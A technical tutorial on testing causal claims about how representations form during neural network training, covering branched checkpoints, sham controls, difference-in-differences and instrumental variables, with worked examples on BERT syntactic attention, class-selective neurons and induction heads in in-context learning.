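### Two copies of one checkpoint

Most training methods keep running averages of past gradients, so two copies of a model with the same weights but different averages will take different steps. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* therefore describes copying the whole training state, including the position in the data, rather than only the weights. Both copies then train on the same examples in the same order for a set number of steps.

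*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* gives an example of strict matching. The researchers made three pairs of copies of the model from each of three checkpoints. In each pair, one copy trained with three times the usual weight decay for 200 steps, while the other continued as normal. Both copies saw the same data, but pairs from different checkpoints saw different data, so one unusual batch couldn't influence all the results. Before taking any measurements, the researchers also trained an unaltered copy twice from each checkpoint and required every weight and logit to match exactly between the two runs.

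Pairing reduces noise. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the scores of paired copies have a correlation of $r$, the standard deviation of the difference within a pair is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With $\sigma$ at 4 points and $r$ at 0.9, the average difference across five pairs has a standard error of 0.8 points. Comparing five altered runs with five unrelated ordinary runs would give a standard error of 2.5 points.

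The benefit is smaller for copies made early in training. Barez and colleagues describe experiments that restarted training from various checkpoints with different random noise. Early copies sometimes settled in different regions of weight space, separated by a barrier of high loss, while later copies tended to stay connected. Researchers should also branch from several seeds, because extra pairs from a single checkpoint can't show whether the result holds for other runs.

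### Difference-in-differences

Economists make a similar comparison when one region adopts a policy and its neighbour doesn't. The regions may have differed beforehand, so economists compare how much each one changed. For a run with a penalty on the representation and an ordinary run, this difference-in-differences is

$$\hat\delta = \big(S^{\text{pen}}_{\text{after}} - S^{\text{pen}}_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(S^{\text{ord}}_{\text{after}} - S^{\text{ord}}_{\text{before}}\big)$$

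Suppose two runs with different seeds give these invented scores:

| Run | Before the penalty | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Penalised | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

The estimated effect is −10 points. This assumes parallel trends: without the penalty, the second run would also have gained 40 points and reached 70%. That assumption is hard to defend for learning curves, which are often steepest in the middle. The estimate also depends on the scale. If we instead assume that both runs would have had the same gain in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the second would have reached 79%, and the effect would be −19 points.

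Branching both copies from one checkpoint makes parallel trends credible, because without the penalty they would have followed the same path apart from random noise. If both start at 50%, and the unpenalised copy finishes at 90% and the penalised copy at 60%, the effect of the penalty is −30 points.

Difference-in-differences is still useful after branching because an intervention may damage the whole network. If a penalty lowers a grammar score by 12 points and an arithmetic score by 4, subtracting the arithmetic drop from the grammar drop leaves 8 points specific to grammar. This assumes that general damage would lower both scores equally, which branching does not guarantee.

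### Ways to intervene

The most common tool is an extra term in the loss. If $R$ measures the strength of the representation, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda R$$

A positive $\lambda$ penalises the representation and a negative one rewards it. Under a penalty, the network may learn to lower $R$ without losing the information. In the toy robot example, penalising the first number in the activations might move the robot's direction into the second number. Researchers therefore need to train new probes on the altered network, including at other layers, to check that the suppression worked.

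Clamping, a more forceful method, overwrites some activations or attention weights at every training step, so the network has to learn with the values researchers supply. Researchers can also steer the model during training. Barez and colleagues describe fine-tuning experiments in which steering along the direction for an undesirable trait, such as sycophancy, limited how much of the trait the model acquired. Gradient routing restricts which weights examples of a chosen concept can update, so that the concept develops in a known part of the network.

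Changing the data is the least specific tool. The same survey reports that 6.9-billion-parameter models didn't acquire certain knowledge related to biological hazards when researchers filtered it out of the training text. This shows that the capability depended on the data, but filtering removes the source of both the representation and the skill, so it can't show whether one produces the other. Filtering can also have side effects. In another study the survey cites, deleting some personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of what remained.

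Whatever tool they use, researchers should test interventions at several strengths and starting times. Degrading the training data early can cause permanent deficits that the same change doesn't cause later, so an early intervention may have an effect even if a late one has none.

Experiments that change the representation during training also need a sham intervention, which disturbs training as much as the real one but leaves the representation alone. For a penalty, the sham could be a second penalty on an unrelated property, with $\lambda$ set so that it changes the weights by a similar amount. Matching the two on final loss would be less suitable, because if the representation does lower the loss, suppressing it would raise the loss, and the sham would have to do extra damage to reach the same level.

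### Syntactic attention in BERT

The grammar study that Saphra described in her Quanta interview, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), used a penalty of this kind. The researchers trained BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatically related words. In "The chef cooked fresh fish", for example, "fresh" depends on "fish", and "fish" depends on "cooked". The researchers called this pattern syntactic attention structure and measured it by how often the best head for each type of relation picked out the right word.

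Chen and colleagues measured grammatical skill with BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. The model is correct when it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so guessing gives 50%. They dated each onset to the point where the curve's slope increased most. The attention structure appeared first and the BLiMP score rose soon after, during a steep fall in loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The order was the same in all three seeds.

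They then retrained the model with the loss

$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{x_j\in D(x_i)}\gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
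|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69% | 67% |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 59% | 74% |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74% | 75% |

GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, which the model performs after fine-tuning. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure permanently, neither it nor the grammatical skill showed a clear onset. They concluded that the model needs the structure to develop grammatical capabilities.

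"Necessary" is too strong a word for the effect on the average score. Ordinary models beat guessing by 24 points, and the suppressed models still beat it by 17. Chen and colleagues write that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these capabilities. The 7-point drop is only about 1.9 standard errors when calculated from the rounded figures, although they report it as significant in a one-sided test.

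The suppressed models also scored 5 points lower on GLUE. If we use GLUE as the control task and subtract that fall, only 2 points of the drop in BLiMP are specific to grammar. This probably subtracts too much, because GLUE tests language understanding, which also requires grammar. The results for the models with encouraged structure suggest that general damage doesn't fully explain the drop in BLiMP. Their loss was much higher and their GLUE score was 15 points lower, yet their BLiMP score stayed at 74%.

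It is harder to tell whether the penalty acts through syntax. Grammatically connected words are often close together and informative about each other's meaning, so a model that can't attend to them loses more than information about sentence structure. A good sham penalty would target attention to words that are equally close but have no direct grammatical connection.

Chen and colleagues also found no correlation across seeds between the strength of the structure and the model's capabilities. This is consistent with the effect of suppression if a model needs only a certain amount of structure and every ordinary run has enough. In the runs where the structure was encouraged, the grammatical skill appeared before the structure stopped growing, which fits this explanation.

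### Brief suppression and bad timing

The last row of the table suggests that a short period of suppression helps. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure, the loss fell sharply around step 6,000, earlier than the main drop in ordinary training. They took this as a sign that the model was learning a different strategy, one that syntactic attention normally crowds out. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual.

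The gain is small, and it was no longer significant in longer runs. Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss of the durations they tried, so some of the advantage over ordinary training may be luck.

Longer suppression delayed and weakened the structure until it no longer appeared suddenly. Models did worst on every measure if the penalty ended during the transition, at around step 6,000. This held even when Chen and colleagues trained every model for the same 50,000 steps after the penalty ended. Stopping an intervention at a bad time can therefore harm the model, so a sham intervention should start and stop at the same steps as the real one.

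### Class-selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, carried out the experiment behind Saphra's example of neurons that respond mostly to cats. They measured how selective a neuron is with

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others. (They added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

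Ablating selective neurons in a finished network couldn't show whether the network had needed to learn them. So they subtracted $\alpha$ times the average selectivity from the loss, with a negative $\alpha$ to discourage selectivity, and trained 20 seeds at each setting. These are the results for ResNet18, an image network, on a dataset called Tiny ImageNet:

| $\alpha$ | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
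|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No significant difference from $\alpha=0$ |

Accuracy fell below the ordinary level only when selectivity dropped to about 0.10 or less. The improvement that Saphra mentioned appeared in only one of the three combinations of network and dataset. In ResNet20, trained on a different set of images, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. In a third network, VGG16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by 0.5%.

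They also checked whether the selectivity had just moved into combinations of neurons, as in the toy robot example. For each layer, they searched for the most selective weighted sum of activations. The selectivity of these sums also fell as the penalty increased, though it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. So the networks didn't need very selective neurons, but they kept selective combinations close to the output, where they have to classify the input.

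Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% at $\alpha=5$. Because a term of the same size had the opposite effect when its sign was flipped, the gain from moderate suppression is unlikely to have come simply from adding a term to the loss. But rewarding selectivity isn't a full sham control, because it also changes selectivity.

### Borrowed attention patterns

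More recent experiments have also supplied a network with structure before it could develop its own. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model on biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested it on new wordings, so it couldn't succeed by repeating memorised sentences. The model first learned how common each answer was. Its performance then levelled off at the level expected from a model that knew nothing about individuals, before it began to learn who had which birthplace.

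The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues suspected that during this time the model was learning to attend to the person's name from the position where it states a fact about them. Until it learns this, errors in the answer send little useful training signal back to the name.

To test this, they saved checkpoints from one run and started a new model from scratch. They replaced the new model's attention patterns throughout training with the ones that a saved checkpoint produced on the same text. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the first run's plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau generally helped more than earlier ones.

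The early checkpoints are a useful control. Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 made learning slower than patterns from before any training, so using a trained model's attention doesn't help by itself. At those steps, the reference model attended little to names and more to the words that indicate the type of fact.

The experiment shows that having mature attention patterns early can make a model learn the skill sooner. But it replaces all the attention patterns at once, and Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't isolate the circuit they had in mind. Their evidence for that circuit is that attention to names rose during the plateau, which is a correlation over training.

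### Blocking weight changes

Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, altered the updates to the weights instead. He trained a small transformer to complete repeated patterns, recorded how its weights moved, and identified the directions of movement that most changed its output. Then he restarted from the same initial weights and removed those directions $u_k$ from every gradient $g$:

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_k (u_k^\top g)\,u_k$$

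If the gradient is (3, 4) and the blocked direction is (1, 0), the weights move along (0, 4). Over five seeds, accuracy on new examples at step 7,000 was:

| Directions blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.7% |
| The leading one | 29.8% |
| The leading three | 21.5% |
| The leading five | 38.6% |
| Others with as much movement but less effect on the output | 86–89% |
| The leading ones, with their weights shuffled | About 96% |

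The last two rows list good sham interventions. The first blocks directions along which the weights normally move about as much as they do along the directions blocked by the real intervention. The second blocks the same number of directions as the real intervention.

Honarvar chose the directions from a run that had already learned the task, so he was blocking the changes through which that run had succeeded. This makes the main result less surprising than it looks. The experiment does show that the network didn't find a good alternative soon, since no run with the leading directions blocked reached 90% by step 10,000. It doesn't identify what those directions represent, and a longer run might still have learned the task.

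### A penalty that works where ablation fails

Changing training can reveal effects that ablation misses. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) studies how well a language model's word probabilities predict how long people take to read each word. This fit improves early in training, then levels off or declines even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. The fit usually peaks around the time specialised attention heads form.

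They ablated heads one at a time at several checkpoints and, after a Bonferroni correction, found no significant correlation between how specialised a head was and how much removing it improved the fit to reading times. They then trained two-layer versions of GPT-2 with a penalty on syntactic attention like the one Chen and colleagues used, which tended to improve the final fit. A second penalty, on the copying behaviour of induction heads, gave mixed results.

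Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that the formation of these heads changes what the model learns afterwards. The penalty may instead have slowed learning in general. The penalised models scored lower on BLiMP, and if the fit gets worse as a model improves, anything that holds the model back might preserve the fit. A control intervention that slowed learning equally would help separate these explanations. The lower BLiMP score also extends the result from BERT to a different type of language model.

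### Instrumental variables

Researchers want to know how the representation affects the score, but a penalty experiment measures the effect of the penalty. Regressing the score on the representation's strength across ordinary runs doesn't solve this, because runs that learn faster may have both a stronger representation and a higher score. Economists deal with this problem by using an instrument, something that changes the suspected cause but is unrelated to the other influences on the outcome.

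A randomly assigned penalty can serve as an instrument. With bars for averages over runs, $R$ for the strength of the representation and $S$ for the task score, the estimated effect of the representation is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\bar S_{\text{pen}}-\bar S_{\text{ord}}}{\bar R_{\text{pen}}-\bar R_{\text{ord}}}$$

Take these invented results:

| Training | Readability | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 80% |
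| Penalty | 60% | 62% |
| Sham | 90% | 74% |

The penalty lowers readability by 30 points and the score by 18, so each lost point of readability appears to lower the score by 0.6 points.

This estimate is correct only if the penalty affects the score only through the representation, which economists call the exclusion condition. A penalty that also weakens other useful information violates this condition. If those side effects change the score by $\gamma$, and the penalty changes the representation by $\pi$, the estimate is too high by $\gamma/\pi$. The sham suggests that $\gamma$ is −6 points. The error is then −6/−30, or 0.2, and the corrected effect is 0.4. This correction assumes that the sham and the real penalty have the same side effects.

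Side effects distort the estimate most when the penalty barely changes its target. If readability falls by only 3 points, a 1-point side effect adds 0.33 to the estimate.

Testing several penalty strengths can reveal problems with an estimate of selectivity's effect. In ResNet18, lowering selectivity by 0.13 raised accuracy by 2.03 points, or about 1.6 points for each 0.1 of selectivity. Lowering it by 0.23 made no significant difference, which gives an estimate close to zero. The two estimates would agree if each 0.1 of selectivity had the same effect and the penalty affected accuracy only through selectivity. Either the effect depends on how selective the neurons already are, or a stronger penalty does other damage, and we can't determine which from these figures.

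Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in their study of grokking, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They measured spectral entropy, which is how evenly the variation in a network's activations is spread over different directions, from 0 (all in one direction) to 1 (perfectly even). In all ten main runs, it fell below about 0.61 before accuracy on new examples jumped, with an average gap of 1,020 steps. When they kept it high by mixing the network's representations during training, the jump came 5,020 steps later than usual ($p = 0.044$).

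Mixing representations could delay learning in many ways besides keeping entropy high, for instance by blurring the information that reaches the output. Truong and colleagues tested one alternative, that mixing changes the overall size of the weights. When they rescaled the weights to match their size in ordinary training, the average delay grew to 8,304 steps among the 28 of 30 runs that generalised within 50,000 steps. The average for all 30 is probably longer. A change in weight size therefore probably doesn't explain the original delay, but the test doesn't rule out the other explanations, and the rescaling may itself have slowed learning. Truong and colleagues don't claim to have shown a fully causal relationship, and in a simpler type of network the entropy fell without grokking.

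### When the skill arrives by another route

The experiment is good evidence that the representation was a developmental cause of the skill if the representation disappears, the skill arrives late or weak, and a sham intervention does little harm. If new probes can still read the representation, the suppression failed and the result is inconclusive. The result is hardest to interpret when the suppression succeeds but the skill is unaffected.

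Such a result shows that the representation wasn't necessary, but the representation may still have produced the skill in ordinary training. Suppose a network can learn a task through representation A or B. In an ordinary run, A forms and the skill appears at step 2,100. The network then makes few errors on the task, so little training signal remains to develop B. When researchers suppress A, the errors continue, so B forms and the skill appears at step 2,700. If they saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, they would date the skill to step 3,000 in both runs and miss the 600-step delay.

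Researchers can investigate this by ablating A in the ordinary copy soon after the skill appears. If the score collapses, the ordinary network was using A at that point, although this doesn't prove that A produced the skill. They can then look for a substitute in the altered copy and suppress both representations in a third copy. If the skill appears when only one is missing but not when both are, the network can develop the skill using either representation.

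The same caution applies to class selectivity. Networks can classify images well with much less of it, but that doesn't mean selective neurons do nothing in an ordinary network. The ablation studies that Leavitt and Morcos review reached different conclusions about how much those neurons matter.

If encouraging a representation makes a skill appear sooner, as it did with the borrowed attention patterns, the lack of that representation was probably delaying the skill. A lack of change is ambiguous, because the network may already have had enough of the representation, or something else may have been delaying the skill. Either could explain why extra syntactic attention didn't raise BERT's final BLiMP score.

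Researchers can also suppress a representation for a while and then let it form. Suppose they copy a checkpoint several times and randomly assign the suppression in each copy to end at step 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000. If the representation and then the skill appear about 1,000 steps after suppression ends in every copy, a shared training trend can't explain the timing. Running the same schedule with a sham penalty would show whether ending a penalty was itself responsible. But the BERT results suggest that some networks can no longer develop the representation normally if the suppression lasts too long.

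## Worked example: induction heads and in-context learning

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns, may account for most of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt. Researchers have tested this claim with nearly all of the methods described above. Later studies have supported one part of it and weakened another, largely because "learning from the prompt" covers two different things.

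### How an induction head works

Olsson and colleagues use the first page of *Harry Potter* as an example, which mentions "Mrs Dursley" several times. When "Mrs" appears again, an induction head attends to the word that followed it before and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley". The same rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model has never seen together.

This usually takes two attention heads in different layers. An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each earlier token, and attends most where the two match. For the query at "Mrs" to match the key at "Dursley", that key has to contain information about the word before "Dursley", which a previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies. An ordinary one-layer transformer has no earlier layer, so it can't form induction heads.

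To identify induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, so that knowledge of English can't help. By Olsson and colleagues' definition, an induction head attends to the token that came next the first time, which they call prefix matching, and raises that token's logit, which they call copying. For a sequence of $s$ tokens, the usual prefix-matching score is

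$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

where $A_{a,b}$ is the share of attention that position $a$ gives to position $b$. In "cat blue seven cat blue", a perfect induction head at the second "cat" puts all its attention on the first "blue". The score covers only prefix matching, so a head can score highly without copying anything.

### Two measures of in-context learning

In-context learning means using the prompt to make better predictions, without any change to the weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much easier text becomes to predict as the model reads more of it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call this the token-loss difference:

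$$\text{TLD} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the average losses on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. A difference of 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

The other measure is few-shot accuracy. The prompt contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model has to continue with "Cairo". This task is abstractive, because the answer isn't in the prompt. In an extractive task, such as repeating the first of three listed words, the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

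Olsson and colleagues preferred the token-loss difference because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and they expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average. But they also found that the difference ended up at about 0.4 nats both in tiny two-layer models and in a model with 13 billion parameters. Large models are generally much better at few-shot tasks, so this result should make us doubt the expected correlation.

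### The transition in training

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, with one training run each. Some were small models with one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and others had up to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one ordinary layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training. During the same period, the token-loss difference jumped, typically from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and the loss curve showed a bump. The ordinary one-layer models had no induction heads and no jump.

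Two sudden changes are unlikely to coincide in so many models by chance. A gradual shared trend doesn't fit either, because the token-loss difference is nearly flat before and after the jump. Something else that happened at the same time could still have caused both changes. Olsson and colleagues ruled out the training schedule, but the timing leaves some room for doubt. In the small models, the learning rate finished its initial rise at 1.5 billion tokens, and the transition came between about 1 and 3 billion. The one-layer models followed the same schedule without a transition, so the schedule alone can't explain it.

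"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" takes a different common cause more seriously. At this point in training, the model may be learning to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. Those other mechanisms might then do much of the in-context learning.

The order of events is also uncertain in the large models. The small models have a snapshot about every 50 million tokens, but the large models have one only each time the token count doubles. For the models with up to 810 million parameters, only one snapshot, at 4.3 billion tokens, falls in the main transition window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Each model has only one run, so nobody could check whether runs in which the heads form late also improve late at in-context learning.

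Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small models without MLPs, medium and causal in small models with MLPs, and medium but only correlational in large models.

### Making induction heads easier to form

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could support induction. In these "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

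$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$ for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is 0, the key at "Dursley" is just the key of "Mrs", so the next "Mrs" can attend to "Dursley" without help from an earlier layer.

One-layer models with smeared keys went through the transition and acquired in-context learning, while ordinary one-layer models trained in the same way did not. In two-layer models, the transition came earlier with smeared keys than without them. The training schedule can't explain these differences, because it was the same in both cases. Combining layers can't explain the one-layer result either, because there is only one layer.

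But smeared keys help any head that needs to know the previous token, whether or not it performs induction, so the change may also affect in-context learning in other ways. That would violate the exclusion restriction for an instrumental variable. The experiment also covered only models with one or two layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore treat induction as the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and accept that other mechanisms may contribute in larger models.

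### Removing heads from trained models

Olsson and colleagues used ablations to test whether trained models use their induction heads. In the small models without MLPs, they found that almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. They did not run ablations on the full-scale models.

The effect of removing a single induction head varies between models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a synthetic copying test to compare removing the strongest induction head with removing each of 24 random heads. Removing the induction head did significantly more damage in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage, or more, so copying also depends on other parts of the layer.

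Early ablations also suggested that induction heads contribute to few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt cite studies in which removing these heads significantly reduced accuracy, including Crosbie and Shutova's *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). Yin and Steinhardt suspected that some of this loss was due to a different kind of head, the function-vector head.

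A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as "name the capital". Todd and colleagues found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) that adding one to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples. To find the heads responsible, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. A head's score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

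One study of 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups didn't overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But heads in one group also tended to score highly on the other measure, usually around the 90th to 95th percentile. Removing many induction heads therefore removes some heads that also carry function vectors.

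To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it severely. But in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although this gap shrank as models grew.

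This removes an important confounder, but the comparison still somewhat favors function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected those heads for their causal effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads for their attention to random tokens. We would expect function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot answers even if both mechanisms contributed. Testing on separate tasks, as they did, prevents overfitting to particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage. The more informative result is that induction heads did no better than random ones in the larger models, because the selection advantage doesn't explain it.

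The balance may also depend on the architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats this kind of ablation on models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. When the researchers removed many heads, few-shot performance depended more on induction heads in these models than in an ordinary one. The study also helps explain why the two measures differ. Apart from the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more harm early in a text, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position. A longer text contains more to copy, and copying it improves the token-loss difference.

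### Function-vector heads that begin as induction heads

These ablations don't show how few-shot learning developed. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models over eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads emerged at around step 16,000 and kept strengthening until the end of training. Many of them had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but the researchers never saw a head change in the opposite direction.

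They suggest that induction may be a simple mechanism that helps the model learn the more powerful one. Alternatively, these heads may implement both mechanisms, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They prefer the first explanation, partly because function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter a great deal.

If the stepping-stone account is right, induction heads could be a developmental cause of few-shot learning even though removing them from the finished model does little harm. However, eight checkpoints of ordinary training can't show whether induction heads are necessary for few-shot learning to develop or merely form first. Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training to find out.

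### Supplying parts of the circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues had already intervened during training in a much simpler setting. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences of handwritten characters and labels. The model might see character A with label 0, character B with label 1, and then A again, for which the right answer is 0. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model had to use the context.

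Accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time, because the model had learned only to pick one of the two labels in the sequence. It then rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. Removing the strongest second-layer head from the finished model lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other single head in that layer hardly changed it. But with only the strongest head left in that layer, accuracy was still 98%. The heads were redundant, so removing them one at a time would have made most of them look useless.

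When Singh and colleagues trained models with only one working head in the second layer, the models still learned the task, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore sped up learning, even though the finished model hardly needed them.

They then clamped parts of the circuit to their correct values, so that the model had to learn only the rest. They identified three parts that the model has to learn together: passing on information about the previous token, matching the current token to it, and copying the label. A simple equation shows why the combination can produce a sudden jump. Suppose the loss is

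$$L = \tfrac12\,(1-abc)^2$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the strengths of the three parts. If all three start at 0.1, the gradient for $a$ has a size of about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, its size is 0.9, so $a$ initially improves 90 times as fast. Each part is of little use until the others work, so progress is slow at first and then accelerates.

The experiments followed this pattern. Supplying the whole previous-token step shortened the transition from about 200,000 training iterations to 75,000. When the model had only the copying part left to learn, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell smoothly.

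In this setting, there is very strong evidence that building the circuit produces the skill, because supplying parts of the circuit makes the skill appear sooner. But the task is extractive, meaning the answer is always in the context, so matching and copying solve it almost by definition. The experiment doesn't show whether the same circuit leads to abstractive learning in a language model.

### Training without a reward for copying

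Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this in billion-parameter models. They first tried to suppress induction heads directly. When they penalised prefix-matching attention, the models learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual place. When they reset the weights of strong induction heads in a smaller model, the model formed about three times as many of them as normal.

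So they instead removed the incentive with a method called HAPAX, which leaves the text intact but ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair seen earlier in the text. After the first "Mrs Dursley", for example, predicting "Dursley" after "Mrs" no longer lowers the loss. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss. They trained an ordinary model on the same data for comparison.

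A sham intervention trained a model for 5,000 steps while ignoring the same number of tokens, chosen at random. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, the sham model 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A general reduction in training signal therefore doesn't explain the loss of copying.

The suppression was only partial. By the end of training (19,900 steps), the HAPAX model had recovered to about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on repeated sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of the HAPAX model's ten highest-scoring heads matched prefixes but made the repeated token less likely instead of copying it.

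These are the average accuracies on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples per prompt:

| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34, with the right answer never among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Word forms and meanings (4 tasks) | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| Translation (8 tasks) | 4.3% | 6.1% |

The second row exaggerates how much HAPAX improves abstractive learning. In a sentiment task with two labels, positive and negative, if the right answer is "positive" and can't appear among the examples, all five examples are labeled "negative". A model that avoids repetition will then tend to choose "positive" without having learned anything from the examples. The HAPAX model's accuracy on sentiment rose from 17.4% with ordinary prompts, far below guessing, to 36.8% with the answer excluded. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%.

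The last two rows are more convincing, because excluding the right answer from the examples barely changes the scores on those tasks. HAPAX did at least as well there despite copying much less. Scores on most tasks also improved when the prompt had five examples instead of one, so the models were learning something from the examples. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results.

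In two further seeds, the ordinary model's token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600. Its accuracy on abstractive tasks, where the examples exclude the right answer, stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose. The HAPAX models had no jump in token-loss difference, but their accuracy rose at about the same time as the ordinary model's. So the jump comes before the skill in ordinary training but isn't necessary for it. The early rise in few-shot accuracy that Yin and Steinhardt saw may have come partly from copying labels.

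Function-vector heads also formed under HAPAX, and few-shot answers depended on them. This counts against the idea that a model must go through the usual surge of induction heads before function-vector heads can form. They may still need a little prefix matching, since some remained under HAPAX.

A stricter variant, which also ignored near-repetitions, reduced copying by 89%, and its average on all 34 tasks fell to 10.9%. This drop may be due to the loss of more induction or to the loss of training signal, since the variant ignored more than half of the training tokens and Şahin and colleagues had no sham that ignored as many.

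HAPAX is much less informative about the token-loss difference, which became negative, because the method stops rewarding the model for predicting repeated text and the difference is then measured on repeated text. Like filtering the training data, HAPAX removes the source of both the representation and the skill. When Şahin and colleagues measured the difference only on tokens that induction can't predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump, so the original jump mostly reflects learning to copy.

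### Changing the training examples

Other recent experiments alter the data. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet reweighted tokens while training a small language model. Suppressing induction patterns prevented the circuit from forming, and amplifying them produced earlier and stronger induction heads.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, also studied in-context learning. In Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, they estimated which training examples most affected the formation of induction heads. Many contained repetitive code or markup. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and repeating them sped it up. Removing or repeating random examples had little effect.

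In-context learning improved or worsened along with the induction heads, which Chen, Luo and Pan call direct causal evidence for a link. This is better evidence than two curves that change together in ordinary training. But repetitive text could teach a model several ways to use its context, and changing the data affects all of them. The result also doesn't conflict with the finding that function-vector heads matter more in large models, because the models here are small.

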